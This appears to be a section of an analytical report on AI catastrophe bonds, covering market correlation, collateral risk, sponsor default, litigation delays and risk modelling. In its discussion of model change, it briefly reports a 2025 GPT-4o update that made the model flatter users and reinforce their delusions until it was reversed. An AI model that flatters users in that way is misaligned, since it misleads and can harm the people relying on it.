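There has been no severe AI failure to study, so the nearest evidence comes from cyberattacks and outages. Many ILS funds have avoided cyber risk because they fear losing money on their insurance contracts and their shares at the same time. Guy Carpenter's *Double-Whammy?* (2023) tests whether past events justify that fear.

The analysts listed 14 major cyber events and dated each from the day markets learned of it. The list includes outages, such as Amazon's cloud outage in 2011, and attacks on infrastructure, such as the ransomware that shut the Colonial fuel pipeline in the United States in 2021. It also includes mass attacks, such as the NotPetya malware that spread around the world in 2017, and break-ins at stock exchanges. The analysts compared the S&P 500's performance in the days and weeks after each event with its performance after all other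 days between January 2000 and May 2023.

They did the same for four events that had clearly shaken the markets: the terrorist attacks of September 2001, the collapse of Lehman Brothers, the arrival of Covid-19 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. These four had a p-value of 0.014, meaning only about 1.4% of ordinary periods were as bad. Researchers conventionally treat p-values below 0.05 as a real effect. The p-value was 0.446 for major cyber events and 0.212 for outages, so the market's performance after them looked quite ordinary.

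The VIX, an index of expected volatility, followed the same pattern. A reading above 30 usually indicates fear in the market. The VIX passed 30 after the known shocks but never after a cyber event. Its highest reading after a cyber event was 27.59, four days after the news about the Colonial pipeline.

The analysts also looked at five of the largest hurricanes of the previous 20 years and concluded that the market's average performance over the next 30 days was very similar for hurricanes and cyber events. But their chart shows 0.009 for hurricanes and 0.17 for cyber events, which are similar only if 0.17 is a misprint for 0.017.

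Guy Carpenter has a reasonable explanation for the lack of a reaction. Share prices reflect expected future profits, and most cyber events impose a large one-off cost. NotPetya did about $10 billion of damage, and a 2012 attack disrupted the oil company Saudi Aramco's networks for almost five months, but neither changed the long-term prospects of companies in general. Outages seldom last much longer than 48 hours, and companies can often use backup systems or manual work instead. Guy Carpenter suspects that a cyber event could cause a lasting market fall only if it disrupted the movement of people, products or money.

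Only some of these reasons would apply to AI. An outage at a model provider might also end within two days. But an official order to suspend a model could last for months, and a company that had replaced its staff with AI systems could not easily return to manual work. Investors might see an AI failure as a sign of more to come, which they apparently did not do with NotPetya.

The study has several weaknesses even as evidence about cyber risk. The analysts picked the four comparison events because markets had fallen after them, so the 0.014 shows only that the test can detect a crash. The test can also miss substantial falls. As the study describes it, a group of events counts as significant only if the market's performance afterwards is among the worst 5% of all periods. If shares return 8% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, the worst 5% of months are those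 with losses of about 7% or more. The S&P 500 could therefore have lost an average of 4% in the month after each cyber event without the result counting as significant.

Guy Carpenter also has a financial interest in the answer because it arranges cyber reinsurance, and *Double-Whammy?* ends by recommending cyber risk to ILS investors. Anyone with a list of dates and share prices could check the figures, so this is no reason to doubt them, but other analysts might have chosen different events.

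The most serious problem is that none of the 14 events was severe enough to show investors what markets would do after an event that triggers a bond. Bonds are designed to be triggered only by events larger than almost anything in the record. In November 2026 an outage hit Microsoft 365, office software that a huge number of businesses use. *Microsoft 365 outage losses expected well-below cyber cat bond attachments* (Willard, 2026) reports an estimate that the outage would cost cyber insurers $100 million to $1 billion, well short of the level at which cyber bonds begin to lose money.

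An event that triggered a bond would cause more economic damage than the insured loss. Currat and colleagues cite an estimate that cyber insurance covers only about 1% of global economic losses from cyber incidents. The share is surely higher for big companies in rich countries, which buy most of the insurance. But even if insurers covered 10% of the losses from an event, a $10 billion insured loss would imply $100 billion of damage, ten times the damage from NotPetya.

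A later event, the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, resembles the failure of a shared AI model more closely than most of Guy Carpenter's examples. A faulty update from the security company crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals around the world. CrowdStrike's shares fell 11% that day. The S&P 500 fell 0.7%, at the end of a week when technology shares were already doing badly. Most affected businesses recovered within days, and investors correctly treated the event as one company's mistake.

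Studies of individual companies also suggest that a cyber incident usually harms the affected company rather than the wider market. Clare and Coggeshall's *Discerning Cyber Risk* examined 176 incidents from 2022 to 2024, each affecting at least 10,000 people, at companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares. It compared each company's shares with the index average, starting from the day the company first reported the incident. The affected companies were less than 1% behind after 51 trading days but 4.9% behind after 251. In finance and health care, the gap exceeded 8%.

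This comparison removes market-wide movements, so it cannot show whether the incidents also lowered the index. It does show that investors punish the company involved, and that they take months to do so. Employees of two related businesses wrote the study, and one of those businesses sells cyber risk scores and would benefit if companies worried more about such losses. But a 5% fall in one developer's shares would hurt its shareholders much more than an AI bond investor.

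### How markets reacted to Claude Mythos

Investors reacted strongly to several pieces of AI news in early 2026, though none of it was about an AI failure. In February, Anthropic launched Claude Code Security, a tool that searches software for vulnerabilities. Stocktwits' *CRWD, PANW, ZS, Other Cybersecurity Stocks Fall Hard On New AI Scare* reports that shares in the security companies Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler fell by more than 10% that week, and CrowdStrike's by 9.6%. Palo Alto had also published weak results, which explains part of its fall.

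On 27 March, details of Mythos leaked before its launch. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto each fell by 5%, according to Stocktwits' *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble*. The S&P 500 lost about 1% the same day, according to ThreatCluster's *Cybersecurity Stocks Plummet Amid Anthropic's AI Model Leak* (2026). The leak should not be blamed for the index's loss, because war had broken out in the Middle East at the end of February and the whole market was already falling.

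The clearest case came on 9 April, two days after Anthropic announced Mythos. Anthropic had given only about 40 companies access because the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Reuters' *US software stocks fall as Anthropic’s new AI model revives disruption fears* (2026) links that day's fall in software stocks to this decision and to a wider fear that AI would take business from software companies. Zscaler closed down 11.4% and CrowdStrike 7.5%, according to CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration*. Yet the broader market rose that day, according to Tech Newsday's *Software stocks fall as Anthropic unveils latest AI model* (2026).

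Bad news for one group of technology companies therefore doesn't always lower the index. Drawing conclusions about an AI failure is harder, because investors were reacting to how well Anthropic's products worked. Software shares might even rise after a failure, if customers kept their older products for longer. The losses would then fall on developers, chip makers and cloud companies, which carry far more weight in the index than Zscaler.

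There are too few cyber catastrophe bonds for their prices to be very informative, though in principle they should be a better guide because a model like Mythos could help criminals cause the events they cover. Artemis reports that cyber bonds sold under the usual American rules for large institutions totalled $1.235 billion at the end of 2025, around 2% of the cat bond market. Many funds hold cyber bonds until they mature, and Artemis has described trading between investors as a recent development. Quoted prices for cyber bonds may therefore lag behind events even more than those of other cat bonds.

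No published price series shows how these bonds moved in April, and the available evidence is mostly opinion. Willard (2026) reports in *Existing cyber cat bonds structured to withstand Claude Mythos turbulence* that the investment manager Man Group argued in July that the bonds would withstand the turbulence. Man Group pointed to two features that Artemis' *Catastrophe bonds and insurance-linked securities news* mentions: the bonds count each event separately, so a hundred medium-sized attacks do not add up to a payout, and a single event must cause very large losses before investors lose anything.

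This is a good argument about an increase in ordinary crime, but it is less reassuring about one attack that exploits the same weakness in thousands of companies, which is also the kind of attack most likely to make share prices fall. The high threshold excludes smaller events, whose timing has little to do with share prices, and leaves investors exposed to the largest ones. It can therefore make a bond safer while making any losses more likely to coincide with a market fall.

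S&P Global reported in July that AI had so far affected cyber claims mostly through more convincing scam emails and deepfakes, and that the feared mass attacks had hardly appeared. CyberCube's Brittany Baker told Artemis in September that investors wanted to buy more cyber bonds than sponsors wanted to sell, because ordinary reinsurance had become so cheap. She had not noticed Mythos scaring investors away, though her company sells its models to this market.

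A better test was under way by late November. *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond* (Evans, 2026) reports that the insurer Beazley was seeking at least $200 million from a new cyber bond. Buyers would have to price cyber risk knowing what models like Mythos can do. But that price would reflect both how likely they thought a disaster was and how much they minded it happening during a crash, and it would be hard to separate the two.

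### Two rare events in the same year

Even a partial link between AI failures and market crashes can make it much more likely that both happen in the same year. Suppose that an AI failure severe enough to trigger a bond has a 2% chance each year, and so does a stock market crash. If the two are independent, the chance of both in the same year is 2% of 2%, or 0.04%, which is once in 2,500 years on average. If half of all such failures coincide with a crash, the chance is half of 2%, or 1%, which is once in 100 years on average and 25 times as likely.

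The bond's expected loss is the same in both cases, so even if a modelling agent estimated it perfectly, investors could not use it to judge whether they would lose the money during a crash. The table gives some values in between and the correlation between the two events.

| Share of failures that come with a crash | Yearly chance of both | Compared with independence | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
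| 2% (independent) | 0.04% | 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.2% | 5 times | 0.08 |
| 25% | 0.5% | 12.5 times | 0.23 |
| 50% | 1% | 25 times | 0.49 |

In the 10% row, the correlation of 0.08 is so small that an investor would probably ignore it, but the two losses are five times as likely to happen together as they would be if they were independent.

These figures are based on a fixed total chance of a crash of 2% a year, so in the last row half of all crashes would coincide with an AI failure. That may seem too many. If AI failures instead add to the other causes of crashes, the total chance of a crash rises to about 3% a year, but the chance of a failure and a crash together stays at about 1%.

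Guy Carpenter's 14 cyber events narrow the range only slightly. None of them led to a crash, but if one in five such events caused one, there would still be about a 4% chance of seeing 14 in a row without a crash. At one in six, the chance would be almost 8%, so the record cannot rule out a link that makes the double loss about eight times as likely as it would be if the two losses were independent. These figures also assume that the 14 events were as severe as the failures that would trigger an AI bond.

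The choice of row therefore depends mainly on judgement about what the bond covers. A bond for one developer's legal liability, with a payout that begins at a few hundred million dollars, might belong near the 10% row, because many triggering events would be too small or too specific to worry other investors. A bond that paid only when a widely used model failed across thousands of businesses could easily belong near the 50% row.

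## Could the same failure damage the collateral?

A severe AI failure is unlikely to destroy a cat bond's collateral, because most of the money is now in short-term government debt, which investors tend to buy when markets fall. The failure could still delay access to the money for days or weeks. The more serious weaknesses of an AI bond are that the developer that pays the spread might be the company that failed, and that lawsuits could lock up investors' principal for years after the bond was due to end.

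### How a bank's guarantee failed in 2008

Before the financial crisis, vehicles often invested their collateral in riskier assets than government debt and relied on a bank to cover any loss through a contract called a total return swap. The vehicle passed the income from its assets to the bank, which paid a steady rate in return and promised to make up any shortfall in principal. If assets bought for $100 million were worth only $90 million when the bond ended, the bank owed $10 million. Investors would lose money on the collateral only if the assets fell in value and the bank also failed. But these two events tend to happen together, because a crisis that ruins mortgage investments also ruins banks that own a lot of them.

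A Lehman Brothers subsidiary signed the swaps for four cat bonds, about 4% of a $13.5 billion market according to Insurance Insider ILS, and its parent company guaranteed them. Claims Journal (2008) reports that the rating agency A.M. Best began to doubt that the subsidiary would meet its obligations as soon as the parent filed for bankruptcy. The sizes below come from Artemis' *Lehman Brothers related catastrophe bonds on credit watch*, and the losses come from Artemis' running list of cat bonds that have lost money.

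| Bond | Sponsor | Size | Principal lost | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ajax Re | Aspen | $100 million | $72 million | 28% |
| Carillon | Munich Re | $84.5 million | $31 million | 63% |
| Newton Re | Catlin | $150 million | $4 million | 97% |
| Willow Re | Allstate | $250 million | $10 million | 96% |

Investors lost $117 million in all, or 20% of their principal. The figure for Carillon is uncertain because the list of losses gives its size as $51 million, which would mean investors recovered only 39%.

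Ajax Re covered earthquakes in California, but its collateral lost most of its value without one. In *Cat Bonds Survive Earthquakes, Decline After Lehman's Collapse* (2008), Unmack and Suess traced the collateral to bonds from another insurance vehicle, Ballantyne Re, which had invested in securities backed by subprime mortgages. Ajax's investors were therefore also exposed to American house prices, probably without realising it. Aspen was paying Ajax for protection, but it told its shareholders to expect a "zero or modest" recovery from the collateral if an earthquake struck.

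*A Comprehensive Overview of the Insurance-Linked Securities Market*, from the American insurance regulators' association NAIC, lists Lehman's collapse as only one of five causes of the collateral losses. The vehicles also held assets that were hard to sell in a crisis, put too much into single investments, and owned some assets that would not repay until after the cat bonds were due. The contracts also did not require Lehman to add collateral as the assets lost value. If Lehman had topped up the collateral every week, its failure would have left only a small gap.

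An AI bond would repeat the mistake if its collateral depended on the AI industry, for example through loans to data centres or a guarantee from a cloud company. Neither of the main proposals suggests this. Reti and Weil expect the vehicle to hold safe assets that are easy to sell, and the AI risk bond would keep its principal in escrow.

### What replaced the guarantee

Insurance Journal's *Cat Bond Market Still Seeking Collateral Solution* (2009) describes several replacements that sponsors tried that year. Some, including Munich Re, bought notes from KfW, Germany's state development bank. The vehicles had the right to sell the notes back to KfW at regular intervals, so they could raise cash if a disaster struck. Swiss Re put the collateral of a $100 million bond into a special issue of World Bank debt. USAA, an insurer that serves the American military, used money market funds, which hold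 short-term debt and let investors withdraw cash at short notice.

By the end of 2012, money market funds that hold US Treasury debt backed 71% of the cat bond market, according to Swiss Re figures in Artemis' *The death of the total return swap in the cat bond market*. Structured notes, including those from development banks, backed 20%. Another 8% was in tri-party repo, in which the vehicle makes a short-term loan to a securities dealer and a third party holds the dealer's securities as collateral for the loan. Total return swaps had shrunk to 1%.

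Even this collateral has caused losses, though tiny ones. In October 2013, a dispute in Congress over the government's debt limit made investors worry that the United States might pay some of its bills late. The Treasury bill fund behind Queen Street III, a $150 million bond for Munich Re, fell slightly below $100 a unit. The bond's rules then required the trustee, the firm that looks after the collateral for investors, to sell the fund and reinvest the money. Artemis' *Queen Street III cat bond principal repayment falls short, defaults* (2014) reports that investors recovered 99.98% of their principal, a loss of $28,375. The rule was meant to protect investors, but selling during a temporary dip made the loss permanent. In a worse crisis, the same rule could force a trustee to sell at a much lower price.

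Niklaus Hilti, who ran insurance-linked investments at Credit Suisse, objected that cat bond investors would face an unhealthy concentration of risk if every vehicle used Treasury money market funds (Insurance Insider ILS's *Credit Suisse warns on Treasury risk*). He was right to worry, because a problem with Treasury bills would affect most cat bonds at once, whereas Lehman's failure directly damaged only four. But investors who avoid US government debt must lend to someone else, and most other borrowers are riskier.

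### Could the assets lose their value?

The US government owes the same amount on a Treasury bill whether or not an AI system has failed. A severe failure could still push down the bill's price if many investors had to sell at once, as happened in part of the Treasury market in March 2020. Investors usually buy government debt in a crisis, but that month many funds and foreign central banks sold it to raise cash. The yield on ten-year Treasuries rose from about 0.5% to about 1.2% in nine days, while share prices fell sharply. The Federal Reserve bought more than $1 trillion of Treasuries within about a month to calm the market.

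Cat bond collateral was largely unharmed because it was held in the shortest-term debt. A rise of that size in yields takes about 6% off the price of a ten-year bond but only about 0.16% off a three-month bill, and an investor who holds the bill until it is repaid loses nothing. Money market funds that held government debt took in hundreds of billions of dollars that month from investors leaving riskier funds.

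An AI failure that set off a crash would probably have similar effects. Cat bond investors would mainly lose income, because central banks cut interest rates in a crisis. If the return on the collateral dropped from 4% to zero, the example bond from the first section would yield 8% a year instead of 12%.

Development bank notes look about as safe. The governments that own KfW and the World Bank back them, and neither lender depends much on technology companies. Repo is slightly riskier. If the dealer failed, the vehicle would keep the dealer's securities, which would be safe if they were Treasury bills but might not cover what the dealer owed if they were corporate bonds whose prices had just fallen. A money market fund that lends to companies is riskier still. In September 2008 the Reserve Primary Fund fell from $1 to 97 cents a share because it had lent to Lehman. A fund that had lent to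 a large AI developer could lose money in the same way, so investors in an AI bond should insist on a fund that holds only government debt.

The collateral would lose most of its value only if the US government stopped paying its debts. An AI failure could conceivably contribute to that, but courts and markets would then hardly be working normally, and a bond couldn't serve its purpose.

### Could investors be unable to reach the money?

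A delay in payment is more plausible. After a disaster, the trustee must confirm that the trigger has been met and order a withdrawal from the money market fund. The fund sells bills or lets them mature, a settlement system exchanges securities for cash, and a payment system moves the cash to the sponsor. When a bond ends without a disaster, the same firms return the principal to investors. An attack or a faulty update at any of them could delay payment without changing who owns the money.

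This happened on a small scale in November 2023, when ransomware hit the American securities unit of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC). The unit, which settled Treasury trades for other firms, disconnected its systems, and a messenger reportedly carried settlement details across Manhattan on a USB stick. For a time the unit owed $9 billion to BNY Mellon, the bank at the centre of Treasury settlement, and ICBC had to give the unit more capital. Some trades settled late, but other firms took over much of the business and the Treasury market kept working.

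A bigger bank would be harder to work around. In 2020, three economists connected with the Federal Reserve Bank of New York modelled an attack that left a bank able to receive payments but not send them. Money would pile up there while other banks ran short. If the attack hit one of the five most active American banks, the disruption would spread to 38% of the payment network on average, and it would be worse if other banks responded by holding on to their cash. The economists also warned that outside suppliers can connect banks that have nothing else in common.

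A widely used AI model could be this kind of supplier. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies provide the models for over 80% of AI deployments, so one defect could spread widely. If a trustee, a custodian (the bank that holds securities for their owners) and a payment processor all used the same model to check instructions, they might all have to stop at once. Currat and colleagues also warn that cyber incidents can destabilise payment systems and cascade from one financial institution to another. So the event that triggered an AI bond might also delay its payout, whereas it is hard to imagine a Florida hurricane doing so.

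A short delay would cost investors little. Going two weeks without $100 million would cost about $150,000 at an interest rate of 4%, and the fund would normally keep earning interest in the meantime. According to Artemis, American regulators once considered letting money market funds suspend withdrawals for up to 30 days, though Treasury funds could have declined this option. A 30-day delay would cost about $330,000 at the same rate. The delay would hurt more if an investor urgently needed cash to cover losses on shares, and it could be very serious for a hospital or small business waiting for compensation.

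The worst case is an attack that corrupts the records of who owns what. The custodian holds the securities on the vehicle's behalf, so its creditors should have no claim on them even if it goes bankrupt. But rebuilding damaged records from backups and other firms' records might take weeks or months. The owners would permanently lose their property only if an attacker damaged several independent sets of records. A sensible bond contract would still name a backup trustee and custodian that did not rely on the same AI supplier as the original ones.

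### When the sponsor is the company that failed

The sponsor cannot access the principal, but investors still depend on the sponsor for their spread, which they usually receive every quarter, according to the law firm Walkers (2024). If the sponsor goes bankrupt, the payments stop.

Investors in ordinary cat bonds have lost little when the insurer behind the bond failed. St. Johns, a Florida home insurer, went into liquidation in February 2022 and missed a payment on its $120 million bond, Putnam Re. The missed payment ended the cover, and investors recovered $119.25 million, according to Artemis' *Investors shouldered costs as St. Johns Putnam Re cat bond defaulted*. The other 0.6% went on the trustee's fees and expenses. St. Johns had paid only three months' premium in advance instead of the more usual six, which was odd given that its finances were already in doubt.

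The reinsurer PXRE stopped paying premiums on a $300 million bond and faced up to $53.4 million in termination charges, according to Insurance Post's *PXRE default cost on dead A&W Cat bond could hit $53m*. Investors in that bond recovered their principal too (Insurance Insider's *Investors reclaim principal as Atlantic and Western Re is triggered*).

These cases were easy to resolve because the cover could end. An AI bond's sponsor would be most likely to go bankrupt just after a severe failure of its own system, when victims had begun to sue but no court had ruled. If a missed premium released investors at that point, the bond would be useless to the victims. The contract would have to keep the collateral available for failures that had already happened. Investors would then wait to learn whether they had lost their principal, with nobody paying them a spread for the risk.

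The closest precedent is a $200 million bond called Cal Phoenix Re, which covered the Californian power company PG&E against claims for wildfires its equipment started. Artemis' *Cal Phoenix Re Ltd. (Series 2018-1)* describes it as the first cat bond to cover the liabilities of a company that isn't an insurer. Investors bought it in August 2018. In November the Camp Fire destroyed most of the town of Paradise, and in January 2019 PG&E filed for bankruptcy. State investigators concluded in May that the company's power lines had caused the fire, and the bond paid out in full in 2020.

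PG&E bought cover from a mutual insurer, which bought reinsurance from Tokio Millennium Re, which bought protection from the investors' vehicle. The vehicle's contract was therefore with a solvent reinsurer rather than a bankrupt power company. AI developers could copy this arrangement, although every firm in the chain would want a fee. PG&E paid a total premium of $26.8 million a year, according to Artemis' *PG&E’s wildfire cat bond cost it almost $27m per-year in premium*, while the 7.5% coupon on $200 million came to only $15 million.

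A developer could also pay more of the spread in advance. On a $100 million bond with an 8% spread, six months' advance payment is $4 million. Covering the full spread for two extra years would take another $16 million. A rich developer could afford that, but a struggling one, whose investors would need the advance payment, might not.

### Years of waiting for a court

Some cat bonds pay out quickly. According to Artemis, Mexico received $150 million five weeks after an earthquake in 2017, from a bond triggered by the earthquake's measurements. But one of USAA's bonds took about 53 months to settle losses from that year's storms and wildfires, because it depended on the insurer's claims. Legal liability can take even longer, since a court must decide who was at fault before anyone knows how much is owed.

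Avalon Re, a $405 million bond sold in 2005, shows how long investors may wait for a fairly small loss. It protected an insurer of oil companies against claims that added up to more than $300 million over three years. It was due to end in June 2008, but the contract let the insurer extend it by three months up to eight times, and the insurer used the full two years. Claims were still open from Hurricane Katrina, an explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in England and a burst steam pipe in New York.

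With four extensions left, the estimate of total losses was $347 million (Artemis' *Avalon Re catastrophe bond maturity extended (again)*). The bond covered 90% of losses above $300 million, so investors would have lost about $42 million. The final total was $314.1 million, and they lost only $12.69 million, all of it from the riskiest class of notes (Insurance Journal, 2010). The sponsor had been right to hold back the money because the estimate was so uncertain. But even investors who lost nothing could not use their principal for up to two years, though they continued to receive interest.

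An AI liability bond could be much worse. The example bond is for $100 million over three years, with 4% a year from the collateral and a spread of 8%, so an investor who is repaid on time earns 12% a year. Suppose an AI failure leads to lawsuits, and the vehicle keeps the principal for two more years. Contracts sometimes pay a reduced spread during an extension, and where the table includes one, it is 1%. The returns are internal rates of return, meaning the single yearly discount rate at which all the later payments are together worth the original price.

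| Outcome | Yearly return |
|---|---|
| Repaid in full after three years | 12% |
| Repaid two years late, 1% spread during the extension | 9.6% |
| Repaid two years late, no spread during the extension | 9.2% |
| Repaid two years late, no spread during the extension, 10% of principal lost | 7.4% |
| Repaid two years late, developer stops paying the spread after the first year | 5.8% |

In the last row, the investor gets back all the principal but still earns less than someone who lost a tenth of it. Because the developer goes bankrupt, the investor loses two years of the 8% spread, or $16 million, and earns no spread during the extension, so the return is only 1.8 percentage points above that on safe assets. The investor has also borne a much higher risk than the modelling agent estimated at the start, because a failure has already happened and only the court's decision remains uncertain.

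These returns exclude the income an investor could have earned by reinvesting the trapped money. An investor who is repaid on time can buy another cat bond and, at the same spread, earn an extra $16 million over the two years. Good opportunities are especially common after a disaster, when sponsors pay more for cover. Funds can also struggle to repay their own investors if they ask for money back while the principal is trapped. A fund can sell the bond, but buyers will want a discount for taking on the lawsuit.

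A strict time limit would solve this for investors but could leave victims unpaid. If the vehicle had to return the principal after two years and the court took four, the money would be gone before anyone won a judgment. Moving the money into escrow after a technical event, as Reti and Weil suggest, would keep it safe for victims but would not shorten the wait. It might also trap principal more often, since some events that met the technical test would not lead to liability. An AI bond with a parametric trigger and no court stage would be much more attractive on this point.

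### What victims gain from full collateral

Setting the money aside is most valuable in the same situation that makes the bond unattractive to investors. PG&E's bankruptcy shows what can happen to victims when money isn't set aside. In December 2019 the company agreed to a $13.5 billion settlement with people harmed by its fires, according to Fire Victim Trust's *About The Trust*. The trust later judged their losses to be $19.57 billion. By the end of September 2026, almost eight years after the Camp Fire, it had paid $13.72 billion, or about 70% of those losses (Fire Victim Trust, 2026).

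An insurer could also be unable to pay if a faulty model produced claims from thousands of its customers at once. A cat bond's collateral would still be available because it doesn't depend on the developer's or the insurer's finances. The contract should pay victims directly, as the AI risk bond would, because a bankrupt developer's other creditors might otherwise try to claim the money.

The protection would be reliable but small. Cal Phoenix Re's $200 million was about 1% of what the trust awarded PG&E's victims, and the $100 million that Reti and Weil suggest for each developer could run out just as quickly.

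Insurance buyers seem willing to pay more for certainty that claims will be paid. *Prospect Theory and the Appeal of Catastrophe Bonds* (Sen, 2024) notes that people in surveys want a discount of more than 20% on a policy with a 1% chance that the insurer will not pay. It argues that insurers behave similarly and pay significantly more for cat bonds than for ordinary reinsurance because the money is already set aside. An AI developer may care less, because the money mostly protects other people after the developer has gone bankrupt. Regulators could change that by requiring cover, and customers might prefer an AI supplier whose victims were sure to be paid.

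## Can an outside firm estimate the risk?

An outside firm could estimate the expected loss on an AI bond, but the estimate might be several times too high or too low, and no one could tell. Estimates for hurricane bonds depend on a long record of storms, a list of insured buildings and good knowledge of how wind damages them. Nothing comparable exists for AI. Cyber risk is the most similar peril that firms already model, and the leading models' estimates of the chance of a very large loss differ by at least a factor of four. Safety audits can show that one developer is more careful than another, but not how often the worst failures will happen.

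### How a hurricane model works

A modelling agent can't rely on past losses alone. The Atlantic hurricane record goes back to 1851, but the worst storms are rare, and a storm that crossed farmland in 1900 might cross a city today. The agent therefore simulates many years, say 10,000, each with a plausible set of storms. It uses the historical record to estimate how often storms form and which tracks they follow, and physics to limit how strong they can become. Verisk's *2026 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses Report* (2026) describes this as exploring what is physically possible and then refining it towards what is probable.

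For each storm, the model calculates the wind speed at every insured building. The sponsor supplies each building's address, value, age, height and construction. A damage function then converts wind speed into loss. For example, a wooden house might lose 5% of its value at 100 miles an hour and 30% at 140. Engineers base these functions on tests and on claims from past storms. The model adds up the damage, subtracts what homeowners must pay themselves, and applies the terms of the bond.

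Suppose the $100 million example bond covers the sponsor's losses between $1 billion and $1.1 billion in a year. In 150 of the 10,000 simulated years, losses exceed $1.1 billion and investors lose all their principal. In another 100 simulated years, losses fall between the two limits and investors lose half their principal on average. The expected loss is (150 × 100% + 100 × 50%) ÷ 10,000, or 2%. The agent also ranks the years from worst to best, which gives a curve of loss against probability. The loss in the 50th-worst year is the 1-in-200-year loss, meaning the sponsor has a 0.5% chance of losing at least that much in any year.

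Hurricane models can be wrong too, and their estimates change as the science improves. But each major storm lets modellers compare their predictions with real claims. Specialist fund managers can also run another firm's model to check the agent's figure.

### The same steps for AI

The simulation needs a list of possible events and a frequency for each. So far, the recorded losses from AI incidents are much too small to trigger a bond. Air Canada had to honour a refund policy that its chatbot had invented. A solar company in Minnesota sued Google, alleging that false statements in AI search results had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Trout and colleagues see a trend towards larger losses, but they also estimate that incidents per use of the most advanced AI fell by about 80% from 2023 to 2025, as incidents roughly doubled each year while usage grew about 4.5-fold a year.

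The paper warns that the data are too noisy for firm conclusions. Even if its estimated trend is right, the total number of incidents quadrupled in two years, and an investor's losses would depend on the total. Neither trend shows how often severe failures will occur, since none has happened.

Modellers can still list ways in which a severe failure might start. Trout and colleagues include a court ruling that makes many companies liable at once, a flaw in a popular application, a weakness shared by all current models, and harmful interactions between AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Two companies' agents might trigger harmful actions in each other, much as trading programs have caused sudden market crashes. Trout and colleagues think at most fifty people in the world study such failures full time. Nobody knows of a limit on the severity of these failures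 comparable to the limit physics puts on a hurricane's wind speed.

To work out who would suffer, an AI modeller would next want a list of which businesses depend on which AI models, much as a hurricane modeller starts with a list of addresses. According to Trout and colleagues, nobody systematically tracks what share of AI agents rely on the same model providers, cloud companies or data sources. A business may not know which models it depends on, because its software suppliers could be using one without telling it. Most application developers keep a second provider ready, which would reduce the damage, but a modeller would need to know how many of these backups work. CyberCube's *AI Demands New Approach to Cyber Underwriting* urges catastrophe modellers to begin including these dependencies, which suggests that the work is at an early stage.

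Damage functions are harder still, because the harm depends on what each business lets the system do and how soon somebody notices the fault. Uncertainties also multiply. Suppose an update makes a popular model unreliable for a week, and an insurer covers 10,000 businesses. On an optimistic view, 30% of them use the model, half of those have no working backup, and each of these loses $1 million, for a total of $1.5 billion. On a pessimistic view, 60% use it, 80% of those have no working backup, and each of these loses $3 million, for a total of $14.4 billion. The pessimistic total is almost ten times the optimistic one, although none of the three guesses differs by more than a factor of three.

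Even applying the contract terms, which should be simple arithmetic, is uncertain for AI. In March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies not written with AI in mind, according to Trout and colleagues. An insurer that sponsored a bond to cover its own AI losses might therefore not know which claims it would have to pay. If the bond instead covered a developer's legal liability, the modeller would have to predict court decisions as well as technical failures.

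### A three-year bond and a fast-changing technology

The houses covered by a hurricane bond change little in three years. The modelling agent usually recalculates the risk each year with the sponsor's latest list of properties, but can keep using the same version of its hurricane model. An AI model from the start of a three-year bond could be badly out of date by the end.

The length of tasks that AI agents can complete on their own is doubling about every four months, according to Trout and colleagues. At that rate, it would double nine times over a three-year bond, increasing 512 times. If agents could manage one-hour tasks when investors bought the bond, they could manage tasks of about three months' full-time work when the bond ended. Even if the doubling time lengthened to eight months, the increase would be about 23 times. As agents handle longer tasks, people will give them more important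 work and check it less often, though this doesn't make a disaster proportionately more likely.

The events of 2026 show how quickly the risk can change. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April. By July, models in the same class had been released and then removed, as Trout and colleagues describe. This took at most four months of a three-year bond's term. CyberCube's *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* calls the model a good reason to review the firm's assumptions about volatility. At the time, CyberCube's models gave a 25% chance that cyber insurers' claims, as a share of premiums, would exceed their plans by 10 percentage points, and a 10% chance that they would exceed them by 20 points.

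A model's behaviour can also change without a new release. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because the model had begun to flatter users and reinforce their delusions. Any business that relied on GPT-4o had a different risk that week without having changed anything itself.

Rapid change helps investors in one way, because developers often fix or replace a weak system within months, whereas asbestos caused claims for decades after builders installed it. A one-year bond would also reduce the problem, though even one year includes three doublings at the current pace. Alternatively, the agent could re-estimate the risk after every major release and adjust the spread. Investors would then not be stuck with an old price, but the agent would need a reliable way to estimate the risk each time.

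### How far cyber models disagree

Guy Carpenter's *Behind the Firewall* (2025) compares three leading cyber models by running them on the same description of the world's cyber insurance policies. The table shows these results beside rounded figures from a 2023 Guy Carpenter study, taken from Pain's *Cyber Risk Accumulation* (2023). The figures are insured losses in billions of dollars.

| Model | 1-in-50-year loss, 2023 study | 1-in-50-year loss, 2025 study | 1-in-200-year loss, 2023 study | 1-in-200-year loss, 2025 study |
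|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberCube | 24 | 24.9 | 33 | 45.6 |
| Guidewire Cyence | 10 | 9.3 | 26 | 24.1 |
| Moody's | 6 | 6.7 | 16 | 20.1 |

In the later study, the highest estimate of the 1-in-200-year loss is 2.3 times the lowest, and the highest 1-in-50-year estimate is 3.7 times the lowest. The gap is even wider for a bond investor, because a bond has a fixed threshold and the models differ more on the chance of reaching it. Suppose a bond pays out if insured cyber losses reach $24 billion in a year. CyberCube's model gives slightly more than a 2% chance of that, Cyence's about 0.5%, and Moody's less than 0.5%. The bond is therefore at least four times as risky under one respected model as under the other two.

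CyberCube's 1-in-200-year figure rose by more than a third between the two studies, although no cyber catastrophe had happened. Insurers were selling more cover, and new versions of the models also changed the results. Guy Carpenter's *Refocusing the Lens* (2024) adds that disagreement over the types of loss insurers cover is liable to fluctuate as modelling firms react to recent events. An investor in a three-year cyber bond should therefore expect the official estimate of its risk to change at least once before the bond matures.

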